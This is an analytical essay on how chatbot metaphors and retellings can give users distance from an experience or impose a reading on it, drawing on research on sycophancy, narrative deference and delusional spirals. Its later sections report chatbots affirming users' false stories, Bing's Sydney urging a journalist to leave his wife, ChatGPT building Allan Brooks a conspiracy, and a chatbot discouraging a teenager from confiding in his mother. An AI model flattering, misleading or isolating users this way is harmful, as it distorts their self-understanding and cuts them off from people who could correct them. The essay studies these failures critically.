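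The second drafts were also more positive, with the average score rising from 0.32 to 0.61 on an automated measure of tone from -1 to 1. The AI texts may have caused this, since models tend to write resolved endings and the Austen rules require one. But some of the windows were dark, and reviewers found that the Poe version tended towards despair. On another automated measure, the second drafts showed more sadness, fear and anger as well as more happiness. They also tended to be longer, which could have affected the tone scores because the first measure adds up the scores of individual words. Kommers and colleagues do not report the tone of the AI versions, or whether people who chose darker windows wrote darker drafts.

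The paper follows one participant, whom it calls Ahmed, through the session. In the quoted passages of his first draft, "issues" threaten the harmony of the university football team he manages, he steps aside for his assistant, and the team wins a competition. In the second draft, the trouble comes from "individuals with egos who couldn't see beyond their noses", and Ahmed later moves on to a more important role in the sport. He moved the story from the third notch of the scale to the top. The new draft is livelier, and it also assigns blame much more clearly. Ahmed may have blamed these people all along and had more room to say so the second time, or one of the AI versions may have suggested blaming them.

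Ten people with expertise in both AI and narrative also reviewed the system. The researchers recruited them from their own network, so their praise may be generous. Many found the retellings clichéd, but some found the mismatches useful because they had to work out why a version was wrong. One said that disagreeing with a version could make readers "think more about what the truth actually is", and another called their final story "very my own". The study did not measure whether the 40 participants felt that their stories were their own.

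### Simulated clients and real people

A conversation gives a model more chances to help rework a person's story. *Reframe Your Life Story* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the Interactive Narrative Therapist (INT), which imitates narrative therapy, a treatment in which clients develop alternatives to the stories that keep them stuck. Before each reply, GPT-4o classifies the conversation into one of four stages: building trust, treating the problem as separate from the person, developing another story, or reconnecting with important people. It then chooses how deeply to probe and uses examples of expert replies to write its own.

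Feng and colleagues compared INT with seven models that had only been told to act as narrative therapists. In one test, GPT-4o played 260 clients and also graded the conversations. In the other, 200 people discussed their own problems, 20 with each of the seven models, INT, and two reduced versions of INT. They rated four aspects of the therapy from 1 to 5. Trained researchers also searched a sample of the conversations for "innovative moments", when a client departs from the problem story, for example by claiming the right to say no. The table shows how INT compared with the highest-scoring of the seven models.

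| Measure | Simulated clients: INT | Simulated clients: best other model | People: INT | People: best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.71 | 3.57 | 3.25 | 2.72 |
| Innovative moments, share of words | 35.1% | 42.1% | 29.7% | 21.9% |

Four of the seven models drew more innovative moments from simulated clients than INT did, but none did so with people. Feng and colleagues suspect that simulated clients are too compliant and make progress that lacks depth. Simulated clients therefore seem a poor way to learn whether people will accept a new story about themselves.

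Among real people, INT's advantage was largest in helping them find an alternative story (3.42 against 2.56). It was no better at reassurance, scoring 3.09 to GPT-4o's 3.11. Ordinary models could already comfort people, so INT's extra structure mainly affected how people described their problems.

The figures for innovative moments may exaggerate this advantage. The published formula divides the clients' innovative words by all the words in the conversation, including the AI's, so shorter AI replies raise the score. In a follow-up with another 30 people, INT's replies averaged 66 words, compared with 113 for GPT-4o. Reply length doesn't skew the share of innovative moments that were of the more advanced kind, which concerns how the person has changed, in this way. In the main study, that share was about 65% with INT and about 50% with GPT-4o.

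The coding does not measure accuracy. Criticism of people who contribute to the problem counts as an innovative moment, whether or not it is fair. If the user who resigned said the team had never valued them, the statement could count as progress even if no one had heard the team's account. The study also did not test whether such statements improved well-being.

### Affirmation and the user's part in a conflict

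None of these studies measured whether a retelling changed people's opinion of their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did, although it studied sycophancy instead of metaphor or story. In one of its three experiments, 800 people recalled a real conflict, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds.

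The researchers had randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of the model. They instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper with the same title). These conversations were therefore designed to influence people, although the affirming version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did.

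In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from an online forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised the poster's behaviour. The affirming replies came from GPT-4o's answers to these disputes, so they are closer to ordinary AI text. But the researchers had chosen disputes in which GPT-4o disagreed with the forum, so the replies are not typical of all its advice. The table shows how the affirming groups differed from the critical groups on seven-point scales.

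| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | -0.49 |
| Imagined conflict, varying how warm the reply was | +2.04 | -1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying who seemed to have written it | +1.53 | -1.03 |

Repairing the relationship could mean apologising, trying to improve the situation, or changing one's own behaviour. Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. In these messages, 50% of the affirming group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the critical group.

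The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people know more about their own disputes. Even so, one conversation shifted their opinion of a conflict they had lived through by about a point.

It is less clear which version of the model caused the shift. The experiments had no neutral group, so the affirming model may have made people feel more justified, the critical model may have made them feel less so, or both. Cheng and colleagues had considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. Any study that needs a literal control faces the same problem, because a user who describes a quarrel and gets only a summary back may conclude that the model sees nothing wrong.

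The experiment on real conflicts also cannot show which group judged its own part more accurately, because nobody else judged who was at fault. The forum's verdict provides a standard for the imagined disputes, though that verdict reflects the norms of one online community.

In an exploratory analysis, affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. The experiments did not test whether this caused the change in judgement. The finding is still relevant to framing, because a story can leave someone out without taking the user's side. If attention to the other person affects people's willingness to make amends, any of the three images for the resignation might make an apology to the colleagues less likely, even if the model never says the user was right.

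How people judged their own conduct depended on whether a reply approved of what they had done. A warm, human-like style made no detectable difference, and neither did telling them that a person had written the reply. These results suggest that a comforting metaphor may influence users mainly through what it implies about fault.

### Relief, accuracy and ownership

The evidence that retelling relieves distress is promising but weak. Negative feelings fell in *Rewriting the Self*, but the study had no comparison group. The experiment with personalised stories had one, and its clearest result was a difference of 0.38 points on a seven-point scale. Participants liked The House with a Million Windows and rated it 87 out of 100 for helping them think about their experiences, but the study did not measure distress. A plain, sympathetic summary might relieve people just as much as a retelling, but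 none of the studies tested one.

A user's relief is also little evidence that a retelling is accurate. People can judge themselves too harshly, so a kinder retelling may correct a mistake. One participant in Yang and colleagues' study had been blaming herself for missing a goal, and the model's version reminded her that there were reasons for it. But people in a conflict may feel better because a model has left out the other side. Users' approval is not enough to tell these cases apart. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones, and many described the affirming model as objective or fair.

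The studies' findings differ more on ownership. People felt little ownership of a finished text written on their behalf, whereas at least some reviewers of the House felt that the story they had rewritten was their own. This may be because the reviewers wrote the last version themselves, but the two studies also used different models, tasks and participants, and only one measured ownership on a scale.

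A strong sense of ownership does not always protect users, either. The participants who asked why the model was trying to be them had noticed its interpretation and could reject it, but someone who takes the model's words for their own thoughts has less reason to examine them. Rewriting might even strengthen this effect, as co-writing may have done with the biased writing assistants. If Ahmed did take the idea of his teammates' egos from one of the windows, he put it into his own words and may now remember it as what happened.

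## When does a metaphor or story give distance, and when does it impose a reading?

A metaphor or story gives people distance when it lets them look at an experience from outside and decide what to make of it. It imposes a reading when they are likely to accept it as the meaning of the experience without considering whether it fits. The same one can do either, depending on how the reply presents it and who is reading. Psychologists and therapists have developed several ways to create distance, and philosophers have described how people lose authority over their own stories. Most of this work is about conversations between people, so it can help identify what to look for in a chatbot's replies but can't establish how often those replies help or harm.

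### Self-distancing

The psychologists Ethan Kross and Özlem Ayduk study self-distancing, or thinking about one's own experience as an observer would. In a typical experiment, they ask people to recall an event that still upsets them. Some relive it through their own eyes, while others imagine taking a few steps back and watching it happen to themselves. Wording can also create distance, as when someone called Sam asks, "Why did Sam stop answering the team?" instead of "Why did I stop?"

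Kross and Ayduk's explanation is that people who step back spend less time replaying what happened and more time working out why it happened. *CyberSelf* (2026), a study of a virtual-reality system based on this research, summarises the main findings. People who spontaneously stepped back from bad experiences reported less distress and brooded less over time. Referring to oneself by name or with third-person pronouns can also weaken emotional reactions to stress. In other experiments, people reasoned more wisely about someone else's problems than about their own, and stepping back reduced the difference. Wise reasoning here included recognising the limits of one's knowledge and considering other people's points of view. A user who steps back from the resignation might therefore be more likely to think about the colleagues who were waiting for answers.

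The finding about spontaneous distancing is a correlation, and people who are already calmer may find it easier to step back. Experiments in which researchers tell people which perspective to take avoid this problem. But they mostly measure feelings and reasoning, usually without an independent record of the event, so they cannot show whether people came to understand the event more accurately.

An instruction to step back also leaves the interpretation to the person, because Sam can take an outside view without being told what to conclude. The image of a sinking ship may also help a user look at the resignation from outside, but it implies who was at fault.

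CyberSelf uses a language model to create distance by reversing the usual roles. A virtual double with the user's face and voice describes the user's problem, and the user gives it advice. Twenty-four people tried three versions (text alone, text with voice, and the full double), and they generally felt better after each. However, the study did not measure distance or compare the role reversal with an ordinary conversation. The researchers also asked participants to immerse themselves in their negative feelings before the first questionnaire and let them end the conversation once their distress had eased. Some improvement was therefore likely whatever the conversation involved.

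### Externalising the problem

Michael White and David Epston, the family therapists who developed narrative therapy, created distance by separating the problem from the person. Their best-known case involved a young boy who soiled himself. White talked with the family about "Sneaky Poo", a character that kept tricking the boy, and asked how it affected each of them and when they had managed to resist it. The family could then work together against Sneaky Poo instead of blaming the boy.

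A therapist might begin by asking the user who resigned to name what happened. If the user chose "the Freeze", the therapist could ask how it came between the user and the team, what it led the user to believe about the team, and whether there was a day when the user nearly answered. Such a day would matter most, because a time when the problem had less power can become the start of a different story.

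Trials usually test narrative therapy as a whole, so they do not show how much externalising contributes. In one of the few controlled comparisons, Lopes and colleagues (2014) gave 63 adults with depression either narrative therapy or cognitive behavioural therapy. Both groups improved, and cognitive behavioural therapy did better on one of the two measures.

Externalising also frames the problem as an opponent, and the therapist introduces that metaphor even when the client picks the name. Critics worry that it shifts responsibility away from the person, since saying that the Freeze ignored the team implies that the user did not. White and Epston intended the opposite. They thought people would be freer to act on a problem once they no longer saw themselves as the problem, and they asked what the person had done to resist it and could still do. A chatbot that only wrote "That was the burnout,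 not you" would be using the metaphor without the questions that make it useful.

### Clean Language

The psychotherapist David Grove developed Clean Language in the 1980s while working with trauma survivors. Clients often describe their experiences in metaphors, and Grove thought that therapists interfere when they paraphrase these metaphors or add their own. A therapist using Clean Language repeats the client's exact words and asks one of a small set of questions, such as "What kind of ...?", "Is there anything else about ...?" or "Then what happens?"

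Suppose the user says of the two weeks, "I went under." A sympathetic listener might reply, "You needed someone to throw you a rope." This adds a rescuer and implies that somebody should have helped. A Clean Language therapist would ask, "What kind of under was that?" The user might answer that it was quiet down there and nobody could reach them. The reply about the rope would then have been a mistake, because the user was describing hiding rather than drowning.

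These questions can also steer the client. The therapist chooses which words to repeat, and asking about a metaphor implies that there is more to find in it. A client who meant very little by "went under" might develop it into something important because the therapist kept asking about it.

Little research has examined whether Clean Language helps clients. Researchers have also used it as an interview method. For example, Tosey, Lawley and Meese (2014) used it to collect six managers' own metaphors for work-life balance. Such interviews can bring out people's own images, but they do not show that exploring an image relieves distress or leads to a more accurate view of events.

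In all three practices, the person does most of the interpreting, but a chatbot that replies with a finished image has already done much of it for the user.

### How people lose authority over their stories

Narrative deference means letting someone else hold authority over the story of an experience central to one's own life. *Narrative deference* (Byrne, 2024) gives several reasons why an ill person might do this. They might defer to a doctor to make sense of an overwhelming situation, or to a partner who cares for them to prevent conflict. In another of Byrne's cases, a man was assaulted by his father as a small child and remembers little of it. He asks his mother what happened and how it affected his character, and he accepts her account, which is much more deference than asking a relative for a forgotten date.

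Unlike the mother, a chatbot did not witness the two weeks of silence and knows only what the user has typed. The user presumably remembers the silence, so if they defer to the chatbot, it would be about what the silence meant.

Someone can also attack a person's authority deliberately. In *Narrative gaslighting*, Fabry (2024) describes how a manipulator makes people doubt that they can give a reliable account of their own lives, such as by disputing what they remember, how they interpret it, or whether they understand a concept such as harassment. Fabry treats gaslighting as malicious, so the concept does not cover an unintended metaphor, which usually leaves the user's confidence intact. But in *Narrative Railroading* (2024), the philosopher Lucy Osler notes that people who have lost trust in their own account may be more likely to accept someone else's. A user whose manager kept telling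 them that they imagined things might therefore be more likely to accept a chatbot's story.

Osler's own concept, narrative railroading, fits chatbots better. Railroading narrows the range of stories that people can tell about themselves, making some more likely than others. The name comes from games that force the player down a single path. Railroading can happen without an intention to manipulate, and it ranges from a slight nudge to leaving people almost no alternatives. It does not have to weaken their confidence, and may strengthen it by confirming what they already suspected.

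Osler explains the process using the philosopher Peter Goldie's account, in which people make a story by selecting events, connecting them and giving them emotional colour. In one of Osler's examples, a family keeps retelling a child's tantrums. The relatives leave out times when the child was kind, link the tantrums to a parent's anxiety, and make the child feel ashamed, until "problem child" seems the obvious description. A chatbot can do all of this in one sentence. "You got off a sinking ship" leaves out the unanswered messages, attributes the resignation to the state of the team, and colours the departure with relief.

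People can still refuse such a story, especially if they distrust its source or if it conflicts with other things they believe about themselves. Osler's main examples are fitness trackers and photo apps. The paper argues from cases and doesn't test how often people accept such stories.

A story that feels clear may also stop people from looking for other stories. *The Seductions of Clarity* (Nguyen, 2021) argues that because nobody has time to investigate everything, people treat a feeling of clarity as a sign that they have thought enough. The feeling usually comes when scattered facts suddenly fit together or new explanations come easily, but a false account can also produce it. Nguyen adds that false accounts have an advantage, because their makers can make them simple and appealing without having to make them accurate. The paper's main examples are conspiracy theories and numerical scores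 such as rankings. Some of these were built to manipulate people, but well-meant systems can have the same effect.

The sinking ship metaphor makes sense of the silence, the resignation and any relief the user felt. If it were wrong, the user would have trouble finding out. Nguyen points out that people discover a bad theory of bridge-building when bridges fall down, but have no such test for mistaken moral reasoning. Judging whether someone escaped from a team or abandoned it is closer to the moral case.

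Nguyen calls the idea a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical research. In the crime experiments, however, readers who could investigate further tended to look for information that fitted the metaphor, so a metaphor may redirect people's curiosity instead of ending it.

### Does apparent impartiality invite deference?

Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, argues that chatbots are especially likely to receive narrative deference. The argument runs roughly as follows:

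1. People talk to a chatbot as if it were another person, even when they know that it is not.
2. They also see it as an impartial technology that draws on a vast amount of data.
3. They are therefore inclined to accept its interpretations of their own experiences.
4. Those interpretations are not impartial, because the training text and personality settings favour some stories and values over others.

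If this is right, users may accept a biased interpretation precisely because it does not seem to come from anyone with a bias.

Parts of the argument have good support. Models favour certain images and plots, as the earlier examples of the river, the goblins and the tidy endings show. Many people also seem to regard chatbots as impartial. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, some participants called an affirming model objective or fair, and Baek and colleagues suspected that people trust a chatbot's motives more than a travel agent's.

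The weakest part of the argument is the step from trusting a chatbot about the world to trusting it about oneself. A model may have learned a great deal about burnout but have only one sentence of information about the user. People can accept its explanation of employment law while ignoring what it says about their motives. Some participants in the study by Yang and colleagues rejected parts of the model's retelling.

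The experiments by Cheng and colleagues also provide evidence against impartiality as the main cause. If impartiality were the main cause, a reply should influence people more when they think a machine wrote it, but who participants thought had written the reply made no detectable difference. However, those participants were judging imagined disputes, and they may react differently when the story is about their own lives.

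Some users may defer even if most do not. According to Byrne, people defer when they trust their own interpretation less than someone else's. Osler's argument is therefore most plausible for users who already doubt themselves, such as those who are exhausted or ashamed.

Osler also describes the opposite danger, that users have too much control. They choose what to disclose, and a model that tends to agree can make their preferred story look as if someone else had confirmed it. In extreme cases, this can sustain a delusion. Both dangers can arise in the same conversation, as when a user hints that the team deserved to be ignored, the model turns the hint into a finished story, and the user accepts that story as an independent opinion.

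### Five criteria for a reply

The practices and failures described above suggest five questions to ask about a reply. These are working criteria, and some have stronger evidence than others.

- Whose image is it? A reply that keeps to the user's own words adds fewer conclusions. But a model can take over a borrowed image by extending it, as the sympathetic listener did by adding a rope to "I went under".
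- Does the reply offer alternatives? This criterion has the best support, because seeing the two crime metaphors side by side helped people to recognise what each implied. The alternatives have to differ in something that matters, however. A choice between the engine, the ship and the fallow field would not help much, since all three favour the user.
- Does it assert what the user thought or felt? The model cannot know this unless the user has said so, and wrong guesses annoyed early testers of the As-If Machine. A claim about someone's thoughts can also change how much they seem to be to blame, since "you knew you had to go" turns the silence into a decision.
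- Does it mark the reading as tentative? "It may have been" invites correction more than "it was" does. But warnings did not stop biased writing assistants from changing people's opinions, and a hedge is a milder kind of warning.
- Is the reading easy to reject? Users should be able to say no without turning down a compliment or confessing to something shameful. It also helps if the reply asks for their view.

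### Four replies to the resignation

The user's message was, "I stopped answering my team for two weeks, then resigned." These are four invented replies:

- Ship: "You got off a sinking ship. Deep down you knew it was going under, and those two weeks gave you the strength to jump."
- Compliment: "I could be wrong, but I wonder if going quiet was the first time in years that you put yourself first. Does that feel true?"
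- Two images: "It could have been like running out of fuel, or like leaving a party without saying goodbye, or like neither. What would you compare it to, if anything?"
- Plain: "You stopped answering for two weeks, and then you resigned. What happened in those two weeks?"

| Criterion | Ship | Compliment | Two images | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose image or reading? | The model's | The model's | The model's, with a request for the user's | None added |
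| Alternatives? | No | No | Yes | Left open |
| Inner states asserted? | Yes | Yes, within a question | No | No |
| Tentative? | No | Yes | Yes | No reading to mark |
| Easy to reject? | No | No | Yes | No reading to reject |

The ship reply fails every test, but a user might notice how much it claims. It is harder to notice that the compliment also imposes a reading, because it opens with a hedge and ends with a question. It offers only one reading, a flattering one, and to reject it the user has to say something like "No, I was just avoiding people." Even a user who answers "No, I'd done that before" has accepted that the silence was a form of self-care. A user who says yes has endorsed the idea and may later remember it as their own.

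The model also supplies the images in the two-image reply, but they suggest different readings. Running out of fuel suggests that the user needed rest, while leaving a party without saying goodbye suggests that other people were left wondering. A user who sees both can tell that the choice of image affects who seems to deserve sympathy. But the party image introduces a possible criticism that the user did not raise, which could hurt someone who is already ashamed, and a tired person may not want to think up a comparison.

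The plain reply imposes the least, but it also gives little distance because it doesn't help the user look at the events from outside. The model could add a question based on self-distancing, such as "If a friend told you they had done this, what would you want to ask them?" This changes the user's point of view without describing what happened or explaining why.

### Objection: no reply is free of framing

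One possible objection is that no reply can meet the criteria, since every reply has a frame. The question in the plain reply is about the two weeks, which makes them the part that needs explaining. It could have been about the months before them, or about what the colleagues did when the messages stopped. Someone who feels guilty may hear the question as an accusation, while someone looking for support may take the lack of criticism as approval, as people did with the neutral replies that Cheng and colleagues considered.

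Osler accepts a version of this point, writing that all narratives are railroaded to some degree because people learn from their culture what a life story should look like. In a later paper, Nguyen adds that people with limited time and knowledge have to take mental shortcuts and trust one another. Anyone working out what a resignation means has to borrow existing words and plots.

But the objection only rules out a reply with no influence. Replies still differ in how much they narrow the user's options and how easily the user can notice this. The plain reply directs attention to two weeks, whereas the ship reply also supplies a cause, a motive and a verdict on the team. The criteria allow us to compare replies, but not to show that any of them is neutral. Applying them also takes judgement, because it is not always obvious when a reply narrows the user's options too much.

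### Objection: some users want a firm reading

Many people ask a chatbot what their experience means, and a list of possibilities can be a poor answer. After a week of lying awake, the user who resigned may want to hear, "You were exhausted, and you can stop punishing yourself." Byrne acknowledges that deferring to someone can bring benefits, and Osler acknowledges that constraints can help people as well as restrict them. In one of Osler's examples, a step counter gives someone a flawed idea of their fitness but leaves them feeling healthy and successful. The hero's journey exercise also increased people's sense of meaning, although it offered only one plot.

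A firm reading can also protect people. Osler describes how a missing or distorted concept can keep people from understanding what happened to them. Myths about rape, for instance, affect whether victims call what they suffered rape. If a user describes a partner's repeated threats and asks, "Am I overreacting?", a balanced set of alternatives could do harm because it would cast doubt on a concept that fits, as a gaslighter does.

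This objection is partly right, so the criteria should not apply equally to every message. A firm reading is reasonable when the user wants one and the facts they have given support it. The user with the threatening partner has described the behaviour, so the model can name it and say why the name fits. The resignation message contains two events and no reasons, so even if the user wants a firm reading, it would be a guess. A better reply would ask what was happening at work beforehand.

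A firm reply can also be easy to reject if it gives its reasons. If the user had mentioned months of night shifts, the model might write, "With those shifts, exhaustion seems the most likely explanation. I don't know how it looked to your team." The user can then correct the detail about the shifts or add what the team said. "Deep down you knew" gives the user no reasons to check.

Byrne also warns that deference, whatever its benefits, leaves a person's most fundamental sense of self vulnerable. A user who has based a new view of themselves on the sinking ship metaphor may find it hard to give up that view when a former colleague describes the same two weeks differently. None of the studies of AI retellings compared a firm reading of an experience with a tentative one, so it is not known which leaves users better off in the long run.

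## What happens when one story runs through a long conversation?

In a long conversation, a story can start as a passing suggestion and later be treated as fact in both the user's messages and the model's replies. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary AI replies rather than text designed to persuade. But much of it concerns people whose conversations ended badly, and it deals more with false beliefs than with metaphors.

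### The feedback loop, turn by turn

Suppose the user who resigned carries on talking to the chatbot. The conversation might develop like this:

1. The user supplies a theme by mentioning that things at work had been going wrong for months.
2. The model extends it, replying that the ship was already sinking and that the user was the one who noticed.
3. The user adopts the extension and adds that the others probably resented them for noticing.
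4. The model treats the resentment as established and uses it to explain the two weeks of silence.

The silence now has a cause that the user's first account didn't include. The model suggested that only the user had noticed, the user inferred the resentment from that, and nobody checked either idea.

A story can reinforce itself over a long conversation because the model bases each reply on the conversation so far, which includes its own earlier guesses as well as the user's facts. The user also hears their own idea repeated in better words by what seems to be a second party, and may take this as confirmation.

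Sycophancy strengthens the loop because a model that tends to agree is unlikely to ask how the user knows about the resentment. Sycophancy remains common in recent models. *FIGS* (2026), a test based on multi-turn conversations, found sycophancy failures in 26.2% to 64.4% of cases across eight models, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate but was also by far the most likely to be too cold.

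In the second step, the model goes beyond anything the user said, which agreement does not explain. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of online discussions among users, describes someone who asked ChatGPT in neutral business terms about firing a person at work. ChatGPT turned the matter into a dramatic story with the colleague as the villain. This is one user's report, but it shows how a model can introduce a dramatic story as well as endorse one.

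### Measuring the loop in 19 people's chat logs

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. The researchers used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion, meaning it seemed to express belief in something impossible or highly implausible. They then estimated how much each such message raised the chance of another.

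The table gives the strength of each influence in log-odds, a scale on which an increase of 0.7 doubles the odds and 1.1 triples them. The half-life is the number of turns it takes for a message's influence to fall by half.

| Direction of influence | Immediate strength | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
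| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but this effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker but lasted longer. The largest cumulative effect was of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, so a chatbot that had begun a delusional story tended to continue it. Mehta and colleagues compare this effect to a flywheel. They conclude that public discussion has concentrated on sycophancy and overlooked the role of consistency.

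A statistical model in which chatbots influenced users also fitted the logs better than one in which chatbots only echoed users. Neither result proves causation, because the method shows only that some messages help to predict later ones. If a user spends an evening on a theory of faster-than-light travel, the chatbot's messages will resemble one another partly because the subject stays the same. An experiment could separate these explanations, but trying to induce delusions would be unethical.

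The labels also excluded figurative language, fiction and jokes, so the study measured how apparent beliefs persist and provides little evidence about how a metaphor becomes a belief. That change may sometimes happen gradually. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which studied the same group, describes a participant who began by using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. The paper also reports that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas.

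### How memory carries a story into later chats

Many chatbots can draw on a user's earlier conversations. The system might save a note that the user "left a failing team that resented them" without recording that the resentment was a guess. The model may then use that note weeks later. If the user asks how to describe their last job in an interview, they could get advice that assumes the team was at fault.

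Stored information can also make models more agreeable in general. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from each of 38 people. They asked five models for advice on disputes from an online forum and checked whether the replies found any fault with the person asking. Adding a profile based on a participant's conversations increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4. The disputes came from other people, so the profiles should have been irrelevant to who was at fault. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant change.

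Memory can preserve a correction too. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested how memory of earlier chats in which a user had made a mistaken claim affected later answers. With one memory system, answers to moral questions were sycophantic 24.8% of the time if the assistant had supported the claim and 15.7% if it had pushed back. When users had admitted the mistake, sycophancy fell sharply in every system tested.

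Some users carry a story into new conversations themselves. Moore and colleagues describe a participant who asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, pasted the message into new conversations and kept refining it. The chatbot eventually told the participant that they had built a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding".

### Affirmative narration

Mehta and colleagues counted messages but did not analyse their plots. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (Roine, Refsum and Rettberg, 2026) examined the stories themselves through close reading, the detailed interpretation of a text used in literary studies. Roine and colleagues call the typical pattern affirmative narration. Performers in improvised theatre follow the rule "yes, and", accepting what a partner offers and building on it, but good improvisers also create tension and resistance. According to Roine and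 colleagues, chatbots follow a rule of "yes, and yes", building on the user's contribution while continuing to validate it.

They identify three mechanisms:

- The user comes to read the chatbot as an intelligent and reliable character. Confident prose, numbered lists and expressions of feeling all help to create this impression.
- The conversation activates a masterplot that gives both sides a role, such as a lone inventor and a loyal assistant.
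- The character and the plot isolate the user from other people, who become outsiders unable to understand.

Their earliest example is a two-hour conversation in February 2023 between Kevin Roose, a technology journalist at *The New York Times*, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The chatbot began by describing itself as a search tool. Roose asked how it felt about its rules and what ability it would like to have, and its answers became emotional and childlike. When he asked who had trained it, it named Alice, Bob and Carol, stock names in technical textbooks. He asked whether these were their real names, and it replied that its trainers were hiding their identities from it.

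Roose then suggested that the chatbot's trainers feared it would become powerful and betray them, which is the plot of many films about robots. The chatbot agreed and listed ways it could do harm. After Roose said he trusted and liked it, the story became a romance. The chatbot said that its name was Sydney and that it loved him, and it urged him to leave his wife.

The romance fits the theory less well than the earlier exchanges. Roose tried to change the subject and the chatbot kept returning to love, so it was hardly affirming what he wanted. The finding that chatbots' messages influence their own later ones explains the romance better, since by then the conversation contained many declarations of love. The story ended when Roose asked the chatbot to switch back to search mode and help him buy a rake.

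### The recruiter and the mathematical discovery

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Canada, spent three weeks discussing mathematics with ChatGPT and came to believe that he had discovered a new framework called Chronoarithmics. Roine and colleagues show that each time he expressed doubt, ChatGPT responded with a new masterplot.

| Reason for doubt | ChatGPT's response | Masterplot |
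|---|---|---|
| Brooks had not finished high school | Cited Michael Faraday and Leonardo da Vinci and criticised formal education | The lone inventor |
| He wanted proof that the idea had practical uses | Presented simulations in which it cracked standard encryption, and told him to warn people | A techno-thriller |
| Government agencies and security companies did not react to his warnings | Called surveillance by a security agency "now probable" | A conspiracy |

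Any of these doubts could have ended the story, but each became the next part of it. The conspiracy explanation was especially hard to disprove because it made the lack of interest evidence that the discovery mattered.

The roles stayed much the same throughout. Brooks was the hero, and the chatbot, which he named Lawrence and thought of as a British butler, was his brilliant helper. Roine and colleagues point out that a hero's journey normally ends with a victory and a return home, but this plot never ended. Brooks therefore had no moment to look back and ask what the events had amounted to. Rogers and colleagues, by contrast, used a hero's journey exercise in which they asked people to make a finished story of events they had already lived through.

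Consulting another chatbot, Gemini, led Brooks to stop believing the story. Gemini's reply described what he had seen as an example of how convincingly a language model can produce a false story. Gemini had not taken part in the earlier conversation, so its reply did not have to stay consistent with the story. When Brooks confronted Lawrence, it replied that much of what they had built "was simulated".

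Casting Brooks as a lonely hero also cut him off from people who might have contradicted the story. Roine and colleagues find more direct isolation in excerpts from lawsuits against OpenAI over the suicides of ChatGPT users. One complaint quotes the chatbot telling a 16-year-old that it was "wise to avoid opening up to your mother". The courts have not yet ruled on these allegations, and lawyers chose the excerpts to support their case.

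### Distributed delusions

Lucy Osler, who proposed the idea of narrative railroading, gives a related account of how a false story develops between a person and a chatbot. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) starts from the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can extend across people and their tools. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook to remember where a museum is. On this view, the notebook is part of his memory.

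Osler imagines Otto replacing his notebook with a chatbot that draws on his earlier conversations. If its list of his favourite places includes a museum that doesn't exist, he may seem to remember the museum and set out to find it. Osler calls this a distributed delusion because the false memory arises from the interaction between Otto and the chatbot. The term is deliberately broad and does not require a mental illness.

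A false belief can also begin with the user. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks discussing the plan with Sarai, his Replika chatbot. When he told Sarai he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. It also called his plan "very wise".

According to Osler, Sarai helped Chail develop his plans, as a journal might have, but also seemed to be another person who shared his view of reality. People often rely on others to check what they perceive, for example by asking a partner whether they can hear a ringing noise too. A chatbot can appear to confirm a user's account in the same way while taking that account as its starting point. When Osler asked Claude how to recover an inheritance that her mother had supposedly hidden in a Swiss vault, it offered practical suggestions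 and did not question the story.

Osler also applies the idea to ordinary life, such as when a chatbot wrongly confirms that a user was the wronged partner in a break-up or the rational one in a family argument. Less sycophantic models would only partly solve this problem, because a model cannot check what happened between the people involved. In the University of Exeter's *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us*, Osler says these systems lack the experience to know "when they should go along with us and when to push back".

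The theory describes how a person and a chatbot can develop a belief together, but it does not establish how much the chatbot contributed. A psychiatric assessment found that Chail had psychosis, with delusions and auditory hallucinations. Osler speculates that Sarai's encouragement may have helped turn his beliefs into action.

### What striking cases leave open

The same uncertainty applies to most of the well-known cases. People who were already becoming unwell may have sought out long conversations with a chatbot, and they might have developed similar delusions without one. Before chatbots, patients had delusions about radio and television. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) cites evidence that a disproportionate number of the reported cases are first episodes of psychosis, but people with no earlier episode could still have been vulnerable.

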